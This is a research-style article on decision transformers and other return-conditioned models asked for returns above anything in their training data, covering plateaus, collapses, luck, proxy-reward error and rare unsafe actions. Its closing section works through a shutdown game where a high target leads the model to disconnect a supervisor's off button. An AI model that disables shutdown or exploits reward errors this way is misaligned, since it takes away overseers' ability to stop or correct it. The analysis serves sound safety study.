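# Risks of conditioning sequence models on returns higher than any in their training data

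## What does it mean to ask a model for a return it has never seen?

Return-conditioned models are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with agents that act over many steps for reward. Such a model chooses its actions by prediction, having learned from records of past behaviour which action tended to go with which final score. To run it, a user states the score they want, which can be any number, including one higher than every score in the records.

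A reward is a number that the environment gives after an action, such as a point in a video game or a penalty when a simulated robot falls. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one complete run from start to finish. The return-to-go is the total reward from the current step to the end of the episode. If an episode's rewards are 1, 0 and 3, its return is 4, and its return-to-go is 4 before the first step and 3 before the second.

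In the usual form of reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trying things out. In offline reinforcement learning, it has to learn only from a fixed dataset of episodes produced by some earlier policy (a rule for choosing actions). Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the example of a hospital, which cannot assign treatments at random to find the best dose.

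### The decision transformer

The best-known return-conditioned model is the decision transformer. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, took the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and fed it episodes in place of text. They wrote each episode as a sequence of triplets,

(return-to-go, state, action), (return-to-go, state, action), …

where the state is whatever the agent observes at that step. Once an episode is over all its rewards are known, so a program can go back and fill in the return-to-go at every step.

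Training is ordinary supervised learning. The network receives the last few dozen steps of an episode, up to and including the current return-to-go and state, and learns to predict the recorded action that came next. Unlike most reinforcement learning methods, it does not estimate how good an action is. Poor episodes are useful too, because an episode that scored 2 is an example of the play that leads to a 2.

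At run time there is no finished episode to read the return-to-go from, so the user supplies it:

1. The user picks a target return, which becomes the first return-to-go.
2. The model takes this number together with the starting state and outputs an action.
3. The environment responds with a reward and a new state.
4. The program subtracts the reward from the return-to-go, adds the new values to the sequence, and goes back to step 2 until the episode ends.

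Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the running figure as a remaining budget. Subtracting each reward as it arrives copies a relation that holds by definition in the training data. But in the data the return-to-go is the reward the episode went on to collect, while at run time it is based on a target somebody chose, which the episode may not match. If the agent hits its target exactly, the figure reaches zero at the last step, which *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) sets as the ideal. A positive remainder is the amount by which the agent fell short.

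### Upside-down reinforcement learning

The idea is about two years older than the decision transformer. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed giving a model a desired return and a time limit as commands and having it produce an action, instead of predicting the return from an action as standard methods do. Schmidhuber expected such a system to follow commands that went beyond its own record, such as "get even more reward within even less time".

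*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned the proposal into a working algorithm. The paper illustrates it with a toy world of four states, whose whole policy fits in a table of four rows. From the starting state, the table gives one action for a desired return of 2 in one step and another for a desired return of 1 in one step, but it has no row for a return of 3.

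Unlike a decision transformer, their agent keeps collecting data. After each round of training, the program draws new commands from a range that starts at the average return of the best episodes so far and ends one standard deviation above it. The agent attempts them, and each new episode joins the training set labelled with the return it actually achieved. When a command is too high, the agent falls short, but the episode becomes a correctly labelled example that helps correct the model in the next round. A decision transformer trained once on a fixed dataset never receives these examples.

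### What the training determines, and what it leaves open

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, a return-conditioned model converges on a definite rule. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive it from Bayes' theorem:

P(action | state, return) ∝ P(return | state, action) × P(action | state)

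The last factor is how often the policy behind the data took the action in that state. The factor before it is how often the return followed when it did. The model thus copies past behaviour, reweighted towards the actions that the stated return tended to follow. (*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same rule with probability densities, for returns that vary continuously.)

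Suppose two actions, left and right, are equally common in the data for some state, and a return of 10 followed left in 10% of cases and right in 40%. The probability of each action given a target return is proportional to the action's frequency times the probability that the return followed it, so with a target of 10 the model should go right four times out of five. If the target is 20, which followed neither action, both products are zero, and turning them into probabilities means dividing zero by zero. Srivastava's table has the same problem, because it computes the probability of an action as a ratio of two counts, and both are zero.

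A neural network outputs an action anyway. The training loss is a sum over recorded steps, none of which has a return of 20. Two networks could give the same outputs on every example in the data and completely different actions at 20, and still have exactly the same loss. The action at 20 depends on how the network happens to generalise, which in turn depends on its architecture, how numbers are fed into it and the course of training. Rawat calls a target far above the data "an extrapolation request" that the training objective does not constrain.

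A model asked for a return higher than any in its training data may still act well. Srivastava and colleagues rely on this kind of generalisation. They give the example of an agent that has hit a ball a few times and should be able to work out that it must hit harder to make the ball go faster. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also allow that a simple, well-structured model can apply lessons from low-return episodes to high-return ones. But whether the pattern in the data continues beyond the returns seen in training depends on the task, and the training loss does not measure this.

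### Three ways for a return to be out of distribution

An out-of-distribution return is one that never appears in the training data, or never appears there for the state the model is in. The term covers situations in which the model's chances of achieving the return are quite different.

A target return can be higher than any in the dataset and still be achievable by some policy. In that case a right answer exists, and more data would reveal it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a small deterministic world in which only such a target is useful. The first action leads to one of two branches. On the better branch, one action earns a reward of 1 at each step, but the policy that generated the data takes it only one time in ten. On the worse branch, the rewarded action earns 0.5, and the policy takes it half the time. Moderate returns are therefore more common on the worse branch, so a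 moderate target steers the model there. Only the better branch can return more than half the number of steps, so the target must exceed that to steer the model to it. In an episode of twenty steps, the chance of seeing such a return in the data is at most one in ten billion.

**The target is unachievable.** No amount of data would give the rule a non-zero entry, so the network has no correct answer to approximate. A user can cause this by requesting a return above the task's maximum. The run-time loop can also cause it, because subtracting a negative reward raises the return-to-go. An agent with a target of 200 that incurs a penalty of 100 then has a target of 300. Srivastava and colleagues encountered this problem in a lunar-landing simulation and capped the desired return at an estimate of the maximum return the environment could give.

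**A familiar return can be wrong for the current state.** A return-to-go of 8 may be common at the start of an episode and unheard of one step before the end. This mismatch can arise even with a sensible initial target, because the return-to-go drifts whenever the model earns less reward than planned. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026), which applies a decision transformer to traffic signals for emergency vehicles, reports such drift in fewer than 2% of episodes at extreme targets on regular street grids, and warns that it may be more common on larger or irregular networks. In *Trust Guided Decision Transformer*, Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) describe a broader version of the problem. At run time, the model's own actions produce the history it takes as input, and after enough steps that history can be unlike anything in the training set, even if each number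 in it looks ordinary. They argue that training then constrains the next action only poorly.

The theory treats the starting state and later states separately. One of the guarantees that Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove bounds how far the expected return can fall short of the target, for rewards between 0 and 1 per step:

shortfall ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

Here H is the number of steps, ε measures how random the environment is, and α is the smallest probability, over starting states, that an episode in the data earns exactly the target. The bound grows very large as α shrinks, and the theorem does not apply to a target that no episode in the data has earned. A second guarantee, for networks trained on limited data, requires the return-to-go to appear in the data for every state, which is much harder to satisfy.

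### A worked example

For example, a task might have ten steps, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and training data with returns from 0 to 10. A user sets a target return of 20, and the agent gets 8. The table shows the return-to-go over that episode, and what it would have been with the same rewards and a target of 10.

| Moment | Earned so far | Return-to-go, target 20 | Return-to-go, target 10 | Range in the data at this step |
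|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Before step 6 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 0 to 5 |
| Before step 10 | 8 | 12 | 2 | 0 to 1 |

With a target of 20, the return-to-go given to the model starts at twice the highest value in the data, an excess of 10 that even good performance cannot reduce. The agent can earn at most 1 per step, and the highest possible return-to-go also drops by 1 per step, so the excess never shrinks, and it grows by 1 with every reward the agent misses. An agent that has earned 8 by the last step still has a return-to-go of 12, which is twelve times the highest value that training paired with that step.

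The column for a target of 10 is less dramatic but perhaps more instructive. Although 10 is the best return in the dataset, one missed reward in the first five steps is enough to leave a return-to-go of 6 at a point where the highest value in the data is 5, even though 6 is common elsewhere in the dataset.

### Why users ask for more, and how much they ask for

The data in offline reinforcement learning are often mediocre, and the goal is to outperform them. Chen and colleagues open with an example in which they train on random walks through a graph and then want the shortest path. A user who requested only typical returns would get typical behaviour. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) states that the return-to-go should be large and should also appear in the dataset, but that a single preset starting value cannot meet both requirements.

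Chen and colleagues chose the target return differently for different tasks. For the Atari video games, they considered one, three and five times the highest return in the dataset. They chose targets of 90 for Breakout and 20 for Pong, which are roughly the dataset maximum, and 2,500 for Qbert and 1,450 for Seaquest, which are about five times the maximum. For simulated walking robots, they mostly used an expert's score, such as 3,600 for the one-legged Hopper. Some of the robot datasets came from a policy about a third as good as an expert, so the target was about three times that policy's usual return. Other datasets included expert episodes, so they had many examples of returns near the target. Chen and colleagues also report that the model can sometimes exceed the best episode in its data, citing Seaquest as an example.

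High targets have since become something of a convention. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* that users generally set the initial return-to-go above the theoretical maximum to push the model towards higher-scoring behaviour, which would make unachievable targets normal for decision transformers. They also warn that setting the value too high or too low hurts performance. Their "generally" seems too strong as a description of the field, because Chen's target for Pong was below the 21 points of a perfect game, and *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) uses the highest return in the training data for several of its benchmarks. Bista advises against targets far beyond what the dataset supports.

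Another option is to calculate the target return from a learned distribution instead of choosing it by hand. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) describes a system that decides when to send users notifications. Its model learns the distribution of returns-to-go given the history so far. The operator requests a quantile of that distribution, such as the 90th percentile, and the program recalculates the corresponding return as the episode proceeds. The target remains ambitious but tied to what the data contain for the current situation, so the method gives up on returns that the data do not contain.

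## What happens in experiments when the target exceeds the data?

Researchers run one trained model many times with increasing target returns and plot the return it achieves against the target. If the two are always equal, the curve follows the diagonal. Once the target exceeds the highest return in the training data, the curve can level off (a plateau), drop (a collapse) or keep rising (extrapolation).

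Chen and colleagues varied the target return they gave the decision transformer. Achieved returns were highly correlated with targets on every task they tried, and nearly matched them on Pong and two of the simulated robots. They also base their claim of extrapolation on Seaquest on these results.

In Seaquest and Qbert, a target about five times the dataset maximum gave little advantage over having no target. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100, the decision transformer scored 2.5 on Seaquest. A network that copied the same data without a target scored 2.1, and the difference was about as large as the spread between training runs. On Qbert, the copying network did slightly better than the decision transformer (17.3 against 15.4).

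### Collapse in a simpler network

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared the decision transformer with RvS, a return-conditioned model built on a plain feed-forward network. RvS has no memory of earlier steps. Its only inputs are the current state and the average reward per step that it still has to earn:

ω = return-to-go / (H − t + 1)

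where H is the maximum length of an episode and t is the current step.

The main example is walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, with three datasets of different quality. The "medium" data come from a partly trained policy. The "medium-replay" data are the episodes stored while an agent trained to that level, so most of them are poor. The "medium-expert" data mix medium and expert episodes. With the medium and medium-expert data, RvS maintained its performance when the target return exceeded that of the best episode. With the medium-replay data, its performance dropped quickly once the target passed a point near the dataset maximum. The decision transformer's performance levelled off on all three datasets.

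Nguyen and colleagues then set the target to an expert's return for three robots and averaged the scores over ten training runs. In the table, 100 is an expert's score and 0 is the score of random behaviour. The "remedy" columns show results with a change in training described later.

| Robot and data | RvS | RvS with remedy | Decision transformer | Decision transformer with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
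| Walker2d, medium | 73.3 | 73.6 | 71.5 | 70.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 87.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 | 76.9 |
| Average of all nine datasets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

The worst collapses are on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and one of them happened with medium data, so a collapse doesn't require very poor data. The table also shows that scores can level off at a low value. On Walker2d with medium-replay data, the two unmodified networks scored about the same at this target, and on Hopper the decision transformer did much worse than RvS. Nguyen and colleagues use "reliable" to mean that raising the target further doesn't lower the score any more.

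Published scores can hide this kind of collapse. The original RvS paper reported higher scores because it tuned the target return for each task. Such tuning requires trial runs in the environment, which offline reinforcement learning is supposed to avoid.

### Why the decision transformer levels off

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to how each network receives the target. A decision transformer receives the return-to-go and the state as separate tokens, and its attention layers compute a weight for each token, so it can give an unusual return-to-go almost no weight and still predict actions well from the states. RvS takes the state and the return as a single input, so an extreme return distorts everything the network computes from it.

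DT-Concat is an experimental variant of the decision transformer that joins the return-to-go and the state into a single token at each step, so attention can't ignore one and use the other. Its performance followed the target return closely within the range of the training data and degraded quickly beyond it.

This is good evidence that separate tokens matter. It is weaker evidence that attention plays down unfamiliar targets, because the experiment measures returns rather than attention weights, and joining the tokens changes the network in other ways. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why attention would play down only unfamiliar targets, since nothing in training rewards that. A simpler possibility is that the model gives the return-to-go little weight at any value. Chen and colleagues suggest that a run of earlier steps lets the transformer identify which policy produced them. If so,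 the recent history already indicates how good the play is, and the return-to-go adds little information.

### Training a plateau into the network

The remedy that Nguyen and colleagues propose has two parts. One makes good episodes appear more often in training. The program sorts episodes into 20 bins by return and draws from each bin with probability proportional to

f / (f + λ) × exp(−|r − r\*| / κ)

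where f is the bin's share of the dataset, r is its average return, r\* is the highest return in the data, and λ and κ are constants. The exponential favours bins near the top. The fraction reduces the weight of bins that hold very few episodes, so that training does not revolve around a handful of lucky runs.

The other part is a penalty, applied to episodes in the top 5% by return. The program adds a random amount to the return-to-go at every step, large enough to raise the starting value to the dataset maximum or beyond, and penalises the squared difference between the network's action and the recorded action. This trains the network to act as the best recorded episodes did when the target is above the data. Nguyen and colleagues define the penalty for RvS because they consider the decision transformer conservative enough already.

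Average scores rose by 18% for RvS and 8% for the decision transformer. Over 60% of the RvS gain came from the two HalfCheetah datasets on which the plain network had collapsed, so the 18% mostly reflects recovery from those collapses. The weighting alone did not prevent collapse on walker2d; the penalty was needed. Applying the penalty to all episodes rather than only the best hurt performance on medium-replay data, because it trained the model to copy the actions of poor episodes when given high targets.

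Capping the target at the dataset maximum would be simpler, but it rules out extrapolation, and the best cap for plain RvS varied from 0.8 times the maximum on the medium walker2d data to the maximum itself on the other two datasets. In Qbert and Seaquest, with targets at five times the maximum, RvS with the full remedy earned returns well above the best recorded episode, while plain RvS scored about zero. Nguyen and colleagues call this extrapolation, but they also describe performance there as much more stable as the target changes, which makes it closer to a plateau above the best recorded return. By copying good play consistently, the model can probably outscore any single recorded episode without using the higher target.

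### A return that exists only in pieces

An achievable return can be missing from the data because the necessary actions are spread over several episodes. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a decision transformer can fail to combine those actions even in a very small task.

The task has two decisions. At each one the agent can wait, which earns 0, or score, which earns 1. It moves on to the next state either way. The dataset contains two episodes:

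| Episode | First action | Second action | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wait | score | 1 |
| B | score | wait | 1 |

The two episodes in the data cover both actions in both states. One waits and then scores, and the other scores and then waits, so each earns a return of 1. Scoring twice would earn 2, but neither episode does this. With a target of 1, a fully trained model waits at the start half the time and scores the other half.

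The data don't determine how the model acts when given a target of 2, so the proof needs an assumption about how the model generalises. Zhou and colleagues assume that, for an input it has never seen, the model's action probabilities are a weighted average of those it learned for recorded sequences ending in the same state. The only recorded return at the start is 1, so a target of 2 produces the same even split between actions as a target of 1. Half the time the agent waits first and can then earn at most 1, so its expected return is at most 1.5.

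The proof therefore mostly assumes a plateau. In the second state, a return-to-go of 1 went with scoring and 0 with waiting. A real network might learn from this that higher targets call for scoring, and apply it at the start as well. The assumption rules this out, on the grounds that the states of a generic task are unrelated. But states in walking and video games do resemble one another, so the kind of generalisation that Brandfonbrener and colleagues hoped for may still be possible there.

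A companion theorem needs no such assumption, but covers only models that see the current state and return-to-go without any history. Zhou and colleagues construct two environments, each with a single state. In the two-step version, "left" earns 1 at both steps in one environment, while in the other, "right" earns 1 at the first step and "left" earns 1 at the second. They choose past episodes for each environment so that the two sets of training examples are identical. Because the best first action differs between the environments, any learning algorithm falls at least half a point short in one of them.

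In a maze experiment, half the episodes in the dataset reached the goal by a long detour, and half went partway along the short route and stopped. A decision transformer averaged 57.2, which is above the dataset average of 40.7 but below the best episode's score of 71.8.

Zhou and colleagues' own method averaged 91.5. It learns a simulator from the data, generates new episodes in it, keeps those whose predicted return exceeds the dataset maximum, and trains a return-conditioned model on them, so the high target is no longer out of distribution. The weak point is the simulator, because keeping the episodes with the highest predicted returns also favours those whose returns it overestimates. On a simulated pick-and-place task, the method succeeded 48% of the time with a transformer as the simulator and never with a simpler network.

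### Newer methods that follow the target more closely

Levelling off is safe in one respect, but it also means that the user can no longer control the model by raising the target. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to make the achieved return match the target. Most of them reintroduce a critic, a network that estimates the return an action will lead to, which the decision transformer did without.

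*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the critic when the model runs. At each step, its system, Doctor, generates candidate actions for many targets close to the requested one. The critic estimates the value of each candidate, and Doctor executes the one whose estimate is nearest to the target. If the target is above every estimate, Doctor therefore executes the candidate with the highest estimate.

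Pei and colleagues deleted the highest-return episodes from Hopper and Walker2d data, then set targets above the highest return that remained. This test suits the question well because the deleted episodes show that such returns are achievable. Doctor's returns matched the targets more closely than a decision transformer's over a wide range, including targets near and above the new maximum. The results are shown as curves, with no separate error figure for targets above the maximum.

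Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, use the critic during training instead. Their method, Q-Align DT, shifts the target up or down by a random amount and penalizes the network if the critic's estimate for the resulting action does not move in the same direction. For each robot, they varied the target from the lowest to the highest benchmark return and measured the root-mean-square error between target and result, which gives extra weight to large misses. Averaged over nine datasets, the error was 9.0 points for Q-Align DT and 21.4 for the decision transformer.

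These errors cover the whole sweep, so they do not separate targets inside the data from targets above it. But a rough calculation is possible for HalfCheetah with medium data, where the sweep runs up to expert level and the data come from a much weaker policy. Suppose a model hits every target exactly up to its best score c, then stays level while the target climbs to 100. Its error would be

√((100 − c)³ / 300)

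Q-Align DT's best score there is 65.3. If it tracked targets closely up to that score and then plateaued, its error would be 11.8, which fits the 12.4 that Yang and Zhang measured. If it had scored zero on targets above 65.3, the error would have been about 49. The original decision transformer scores 42.6. Its error would be 29.8 if it ignored the target completely, and its measured error was 29.2. Its plateau on this dataset therefore seems to cover the whole range, which suggests that the return-to-go had little influence even at familiar values. A single policy produced the data, so there was little variation in return to learn from.

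### Does following the target remove the protection?

Chen and colleagues conjectured that the decision transformer needs no special caution because it never optimises against a learned estimate of value. Methods that do so tend to find and exploit the estimate's errors. Doctor and Q-Align DT give up part of that advantage. Yang and Zhang prove that, as the target grows without limit, their model chooses whichever action the critic rates highest. The proof assumes that the data cover every action, which is the condition under which a critic is easiest to trust. Pei and colleagues bound the gap between the target and the true value of the chosen action by

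gap ≤ ρ + 2ε

where ρ is the gap for the best candidate and ε is the critic's largest error on the candidates. Nothing in the bound keeps ε small when the target is far above the data.

The protection mostly held in the benchmarks. Adding random noise to Q-Align DT's critic during training lowered its score on walker2d only from 95.1 to 90.7. Random noise is a mild test, however, because errors that consistently favour bad actions would do more harm. Scores fell much further when Yang and Zhang made the penalty stricter, so that it kept pushing higher targets towards higher estimates even where the order was already right. The score dropped from 102.5 to 42.9 on Hopper and from 95.1 to 14.3 on walker2d, but barely changed on HalfCheetah. Yang and Zhang attribute the drops to actions being pushed beyond the region where the critic is reliable.

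The critic's reliability depends on the task. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with actual returns on Hopper, where the robot earns reward at every step, but 0.26 in a maze that gives reward only at the goal.

A different design shows the same trade-off without a critic. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, point out that a history of returns-to-go contains only the latest value and the rewards already received, and that in the standard theory past rewards don't help in choosing an action. They therefore remove the return-to-go from the transformer's input and use the latest value to rescale and shift the transformer's output just before the network predicts an action. This improved benchmark scores over the original decision transformer, but it also means attention can no longer reduce the influence of an unusual target.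 The rescaling comes from a single linear layer, so its effect keeps growing with the target. If Nguyen and colleagues are right about attention, this network should be more prone to collapse than the original, but benchmark scores alone can't confirm that.

### From simulated robots to larger systems

The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards. The decision transformer that Nguyen and colleagues used for the robots has three layers, each 128 units wide, and learns one task from at most a couple of million steps. Joining two of its input tokens was enough to make its performance collapse, rather than level off, when the target exceeded the data. Because the result depends on such a detail, we can infer little from it about a large language model that has learned from many kinds of text and receives its target as a phrase in a prompt.

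The tasks are also forgiving. HalfCheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so a higher return nearly always means better running, and failure means only that a robot falls over. Pei and colleagues use a more realistic test, a simulated clinic, where they count adverse events separately from the return. Compared with a model that copied the simulated clinicians, Doctor cut adverse events by 52% at a moderate target and by 40% at an aggressive one. The aggressive target brought higher returns but more adverse events than the moderate one, although both targets were below the best return in the data. The decision transformer's behaviour hardly changed between the two targets.

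Finally, a benchmark can be rerun, so Yang and Zhang could try thirty episodes at every target and see where the curve bends. A hospital has no such curve for its patients, so it would have to choose its target without knowing which of the three outcomes to expect.

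## Can a correct prediction still be a bad action?

Many of the failures described so far occur because networks generalise badly to unfamiliar targets, and better training might fix them. But a return-conditioned model that has learned exactly the right probabilities can still act badly. It predicts which action tends to appear in episodes that end with a given return, while the user wants the action that makes a high return likely.

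A correct prediction can still be a bad action when high returns depend on luck, or when the reward is a faulty measure of what the user wants. Both problems can arise at high returns that are already in the data. A correct prediction can also be a bad action when the target return is almost impossible to reach without some rare, unsafe action. This problem is more closely tied to unseen returns, because it appears at targets that ordinary behaviour hardly ever reaches.

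### Luck

In a game with one decision, an agent can take a guaranteed 1 point or gamble on a 1% chance of 10 points. Raymond D (2024) points out in *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* that a model given a target of 10 always gambles, because every recorded return of 10 followed a gamble. It therefore averages 0.1 points when it could have had 1. This happens no matter how often the recorded agents gambled, as long as at least one of them won, and more data doesn't help.

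Even a target that isn't extreme can lead to bad actions. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with a sure reward of 1 and two gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles sometimes pays exactly 1. If the agents in the training data chose the three actions equally often, a third of the episodes with a return of 1 came from that gamble. A model with a target of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, even though the sure action always returns 1.

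Targets higher than any return in the data can make this worse. Suppose Raymond D's game lasts ten rounds and the dataset contains 10,000 episodes of random play. The best return in it is probably no higher than 28, from two winning gambles and eight banked points. A return of 30 requires exactly three wins and no banked points. If the target were 30, a model that predicted the game perfectly would therefore gamble in each of the first eight rounds. It would lose all eight gambles in 92% of episodes, while a player who always banks gets 10 points.

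The bound that Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved on the shortfall shows when return conditioning avoids this problem. The bound requires that the target return appear in the data for every starting state and that the environment be nearly deterministic, meaning that each action in each state has one usual result and departs from it with probability at most ε. If the environment is fully deterministic and the target is the best achievable return from the starting state, the model acts optimally.

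"Nearly" is a demanding condition because the bound depends on ε divided by α, where α is the probability of the target return in the data. The one-round gamble departs from its usual result only 1% of the time, so ε is 0.01. But if half the recorded players gambled, α is 0.005, and the bound allows a shortfall of about twice the highest possible return, so it guarantees nothing. A little randomness does little harm when the target return is common, but when the target return is rare, nearly every example of it can be due to chance.

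Sometimes no target return makes the model choose the good action reliably. In another of Brandfonbrener's examples, with the small probability set to 1%, a good action gives a return of 1 with 99% probability and a bad action does so with 1% probability, but the recorded policy takes the good action only 1% of the time. Both actions then account for the same number of returns of 1, so a model given a target of 1 chooses each action half the time. The only other return in the data is 0, and a model given that target chooses the bad action almost every time.

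### A driving experiment

Most offline reinforcement learning benchmarks are nearly deterministic, which Paster and colleagues say has hidden the problem. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses a driving task with a random outcome. A car follows another along a straight road for ten seconds. Half the time the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment, and half the time it speeds away. The following car can't tell in advance which will happen. It earns reward for distance travelled and loses 100 for a crash. The training data come from controllers that range from cautious to reckless.

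| Driver | Average return | Runs without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer, target at the dataset maximum | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision transformer, target at the best controller's average | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% |
| Network that copies the data without a target | 58.0 | 100% |
| Best controller in the data | 78.6 | 100% |

When its target was the highest return in the dataset, the decision transformer crashed every time the leading car braked. A correct prediction leads to this behaviour because the highest returns came from cars that drove fast behind a leader that happened to speed away. The target based on the best controller's average return prevented the crashes, but the car then held back even when the road was clear. Villaflor and colleagues found the best hand-tuned target "quite arbitrary" and expect it to be hard to find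 in more complex settings.

The effect is less clear in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. On routes through a town with dense traffic, the decision transformer succeeded in 92% of runs with the maximum target and 96% with a tuned one, but results with the maximum target varied by about 7 points between training runs. On a harder set of routes, the decision transformer scored 63.4 with the maximum target, while copying without a target scored 51.7, so a target that was too high was probably still better there than no target.

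### Separating skill from chance

The remedies replace the return with something the agent controls. Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably achieve a goal only if the goal carries no information about how chance events in the environment turned out. Their method, ESPER, sorts episodes into clusters using a network trained to discard any information that would help predict the environment's next state, and labels each episode with the average return of its cluster. A lucky gamble and an unlucky one get the same low label, so a high target no longer leads to gambling.

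On a scale where the best possible average is 1, ESPER raised the score in the gambling game from −0.02 to 1.0. It also scored higher than ordinary return conditioning in Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent (0.99 versus 0.8) and in the puzzle game 2048 (0.81 versus 0.57).

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) object in *Dichotomy of Control* that ESPER doesn't account for chance in the rewards. They add that the model may mix two very different behaviours if they have the same average return. Their method replaces the numerical target with a code for the future of each episode, which a network learns under a constraint that removes information about chance events. At run time, the program samples many codes, estimates the average return for each and uses the one with the highest estimate.

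Villaflor and colleagues use a more cautious program, which models the driver and the traffic separately and chooses the plan whose worst predicted outcome is best. It averaged 78.5 on the braking task without a crash.

These methods correct for luck, but they don't make it safe to condition on unseen returns. A user of ESPER can still set a target above the average return of every cluster, and that target is again out of distribution.

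### Errors in the reward

A return can also be high because the reward is wrong. Designers often reward a proxy for what they want, such as points in a racing game when they want the agent to finish the course. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the measured score as

U = V + X

where V is the true quality and X is the error. They study the average of V among outcomes whose measured score is at least t, as t grows.

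The result depends on how fast extreme values become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they become rare more slowly than any exponential. If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and the tail of true quality is sufficiently lighter, then

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

The right-hand side is the average quality without selection, so the gain from requiring a high score tends to zero. If the probability of large errors instead falls faster than any exponential, and true quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound as the required score rises.

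Suppose, for example, that true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a scoring glitch adds a random amount between 0 and 20 to the score of one episode in 1,000. The table shows the episodes that match each target score.

| Target score | Share with a glitch | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 27% | 2.9 |
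| 5 | 97% | 0.1 |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

Raising the target from 2 to 3 improves the result, but at 5 almost all of the gain is gone. (The glitch adds at most 20, so the example imitates a heavy tail only over this range.) This problem can occur even when the target return appears in the training data. In a dataset of 10,000 episodes, the highest score would almost certainly come from a glitch, so a user who set the target to the dataset maximum would in effect be asking the model for a glitch.

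Both theorems assume that the error is independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues concede seems not to hold in practice. They also show that without independence, light tails are not enough. In their counterexample, the error is normally distributed when quality is within one standard deviation of its average, and zero otherwise. The error is never biased, but only mediocre outcomes can have a large one, so they get the highest scores and average quality again falls back to zero. Kwa and colleagues found that two open-source reward models for language appeared light-tailed, which is reassuring only if their errors are also close to independent of quality.

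The assumption of independent errors also limits how bad the result can be, because selecting for high scores then can't push average quality below its starting point. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas, 2023), the original version of the argument, uses "catastrophic" to mean that the outcome is as bad as with no selection. A commenter on it argues that real proxies fail differently. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world with more replicas of people than people. In such cases, a higher score could go with lower quality.

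A later comment points to a 2025 theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw that assumes a minimum correlation between proxy and true reward. The theorem bounds the gap between the two rewards if the new policy's chi-squared divergence from a reference policy, a measure of how far its behaviour has moved, stays below a limit. Conditioning on an outcome with probability p produces a divergence of 1/p − 1, which is 9 for a return in the top tenth, 999 for one in the top thousandth, and infinite for a return that the reference policy never earns.

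### Rare unsafe actions

Imitation gives some protection against unsafe shortcuts. If the people who produced the data never deceived anyone or tampered with an off switch, a model trained on their behaviour should rarely do so, even when doing so would earn a higher reward. This is because the model still weights each action by how common it was in the data.

*Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* illustrates this with a shutdown game. A player plays an Atari game for points. In each game, a supervisor has a 1% chance of pressing a button that stops the player and sets its reward to 0. The player can disconnect the button at any time, and the best policy is to do so immediately. A decision transformer trained on players who rarely disconnect the button would learn that even very successful players leave it connected.

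Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 training agents disconnects the shutdown button at the start, and that the agents otherwise play equally well. Agents that disconnect the button always avoid shutdown, and the rest avoid it 99% of the time. About 0.1% of high scorers then disconnected the button, almost the same share as among all agents, so a high target barely changes the model's behaviour.

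A commenter replied that the result could be very different if the supervisor might press the button at any step and the user asked for a score higher than any in the data. Suppose the target requires surviving 1,000 steps, with a 1% risk of shutdown at each. An agent that leaves the button connected survives with probability 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If 1,000 of a million training agents disconnected the button, all of them survive, along with about 43 of the others. About 96% of the survivors therefore disconnected the button, and a model that predicts correctly would usually do the same. The commenter concluded that decision transformers will seldom deal with "rare threats" but can learn to deal with "rare bottlenecks".

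About one episode in 960 would reach such a return, so a large dataset would contain examples, and the model could learn the 96% directly. A dataset of 200 episodes would probably contain none, so the model would have to infer from shorter games what a longer one requires.

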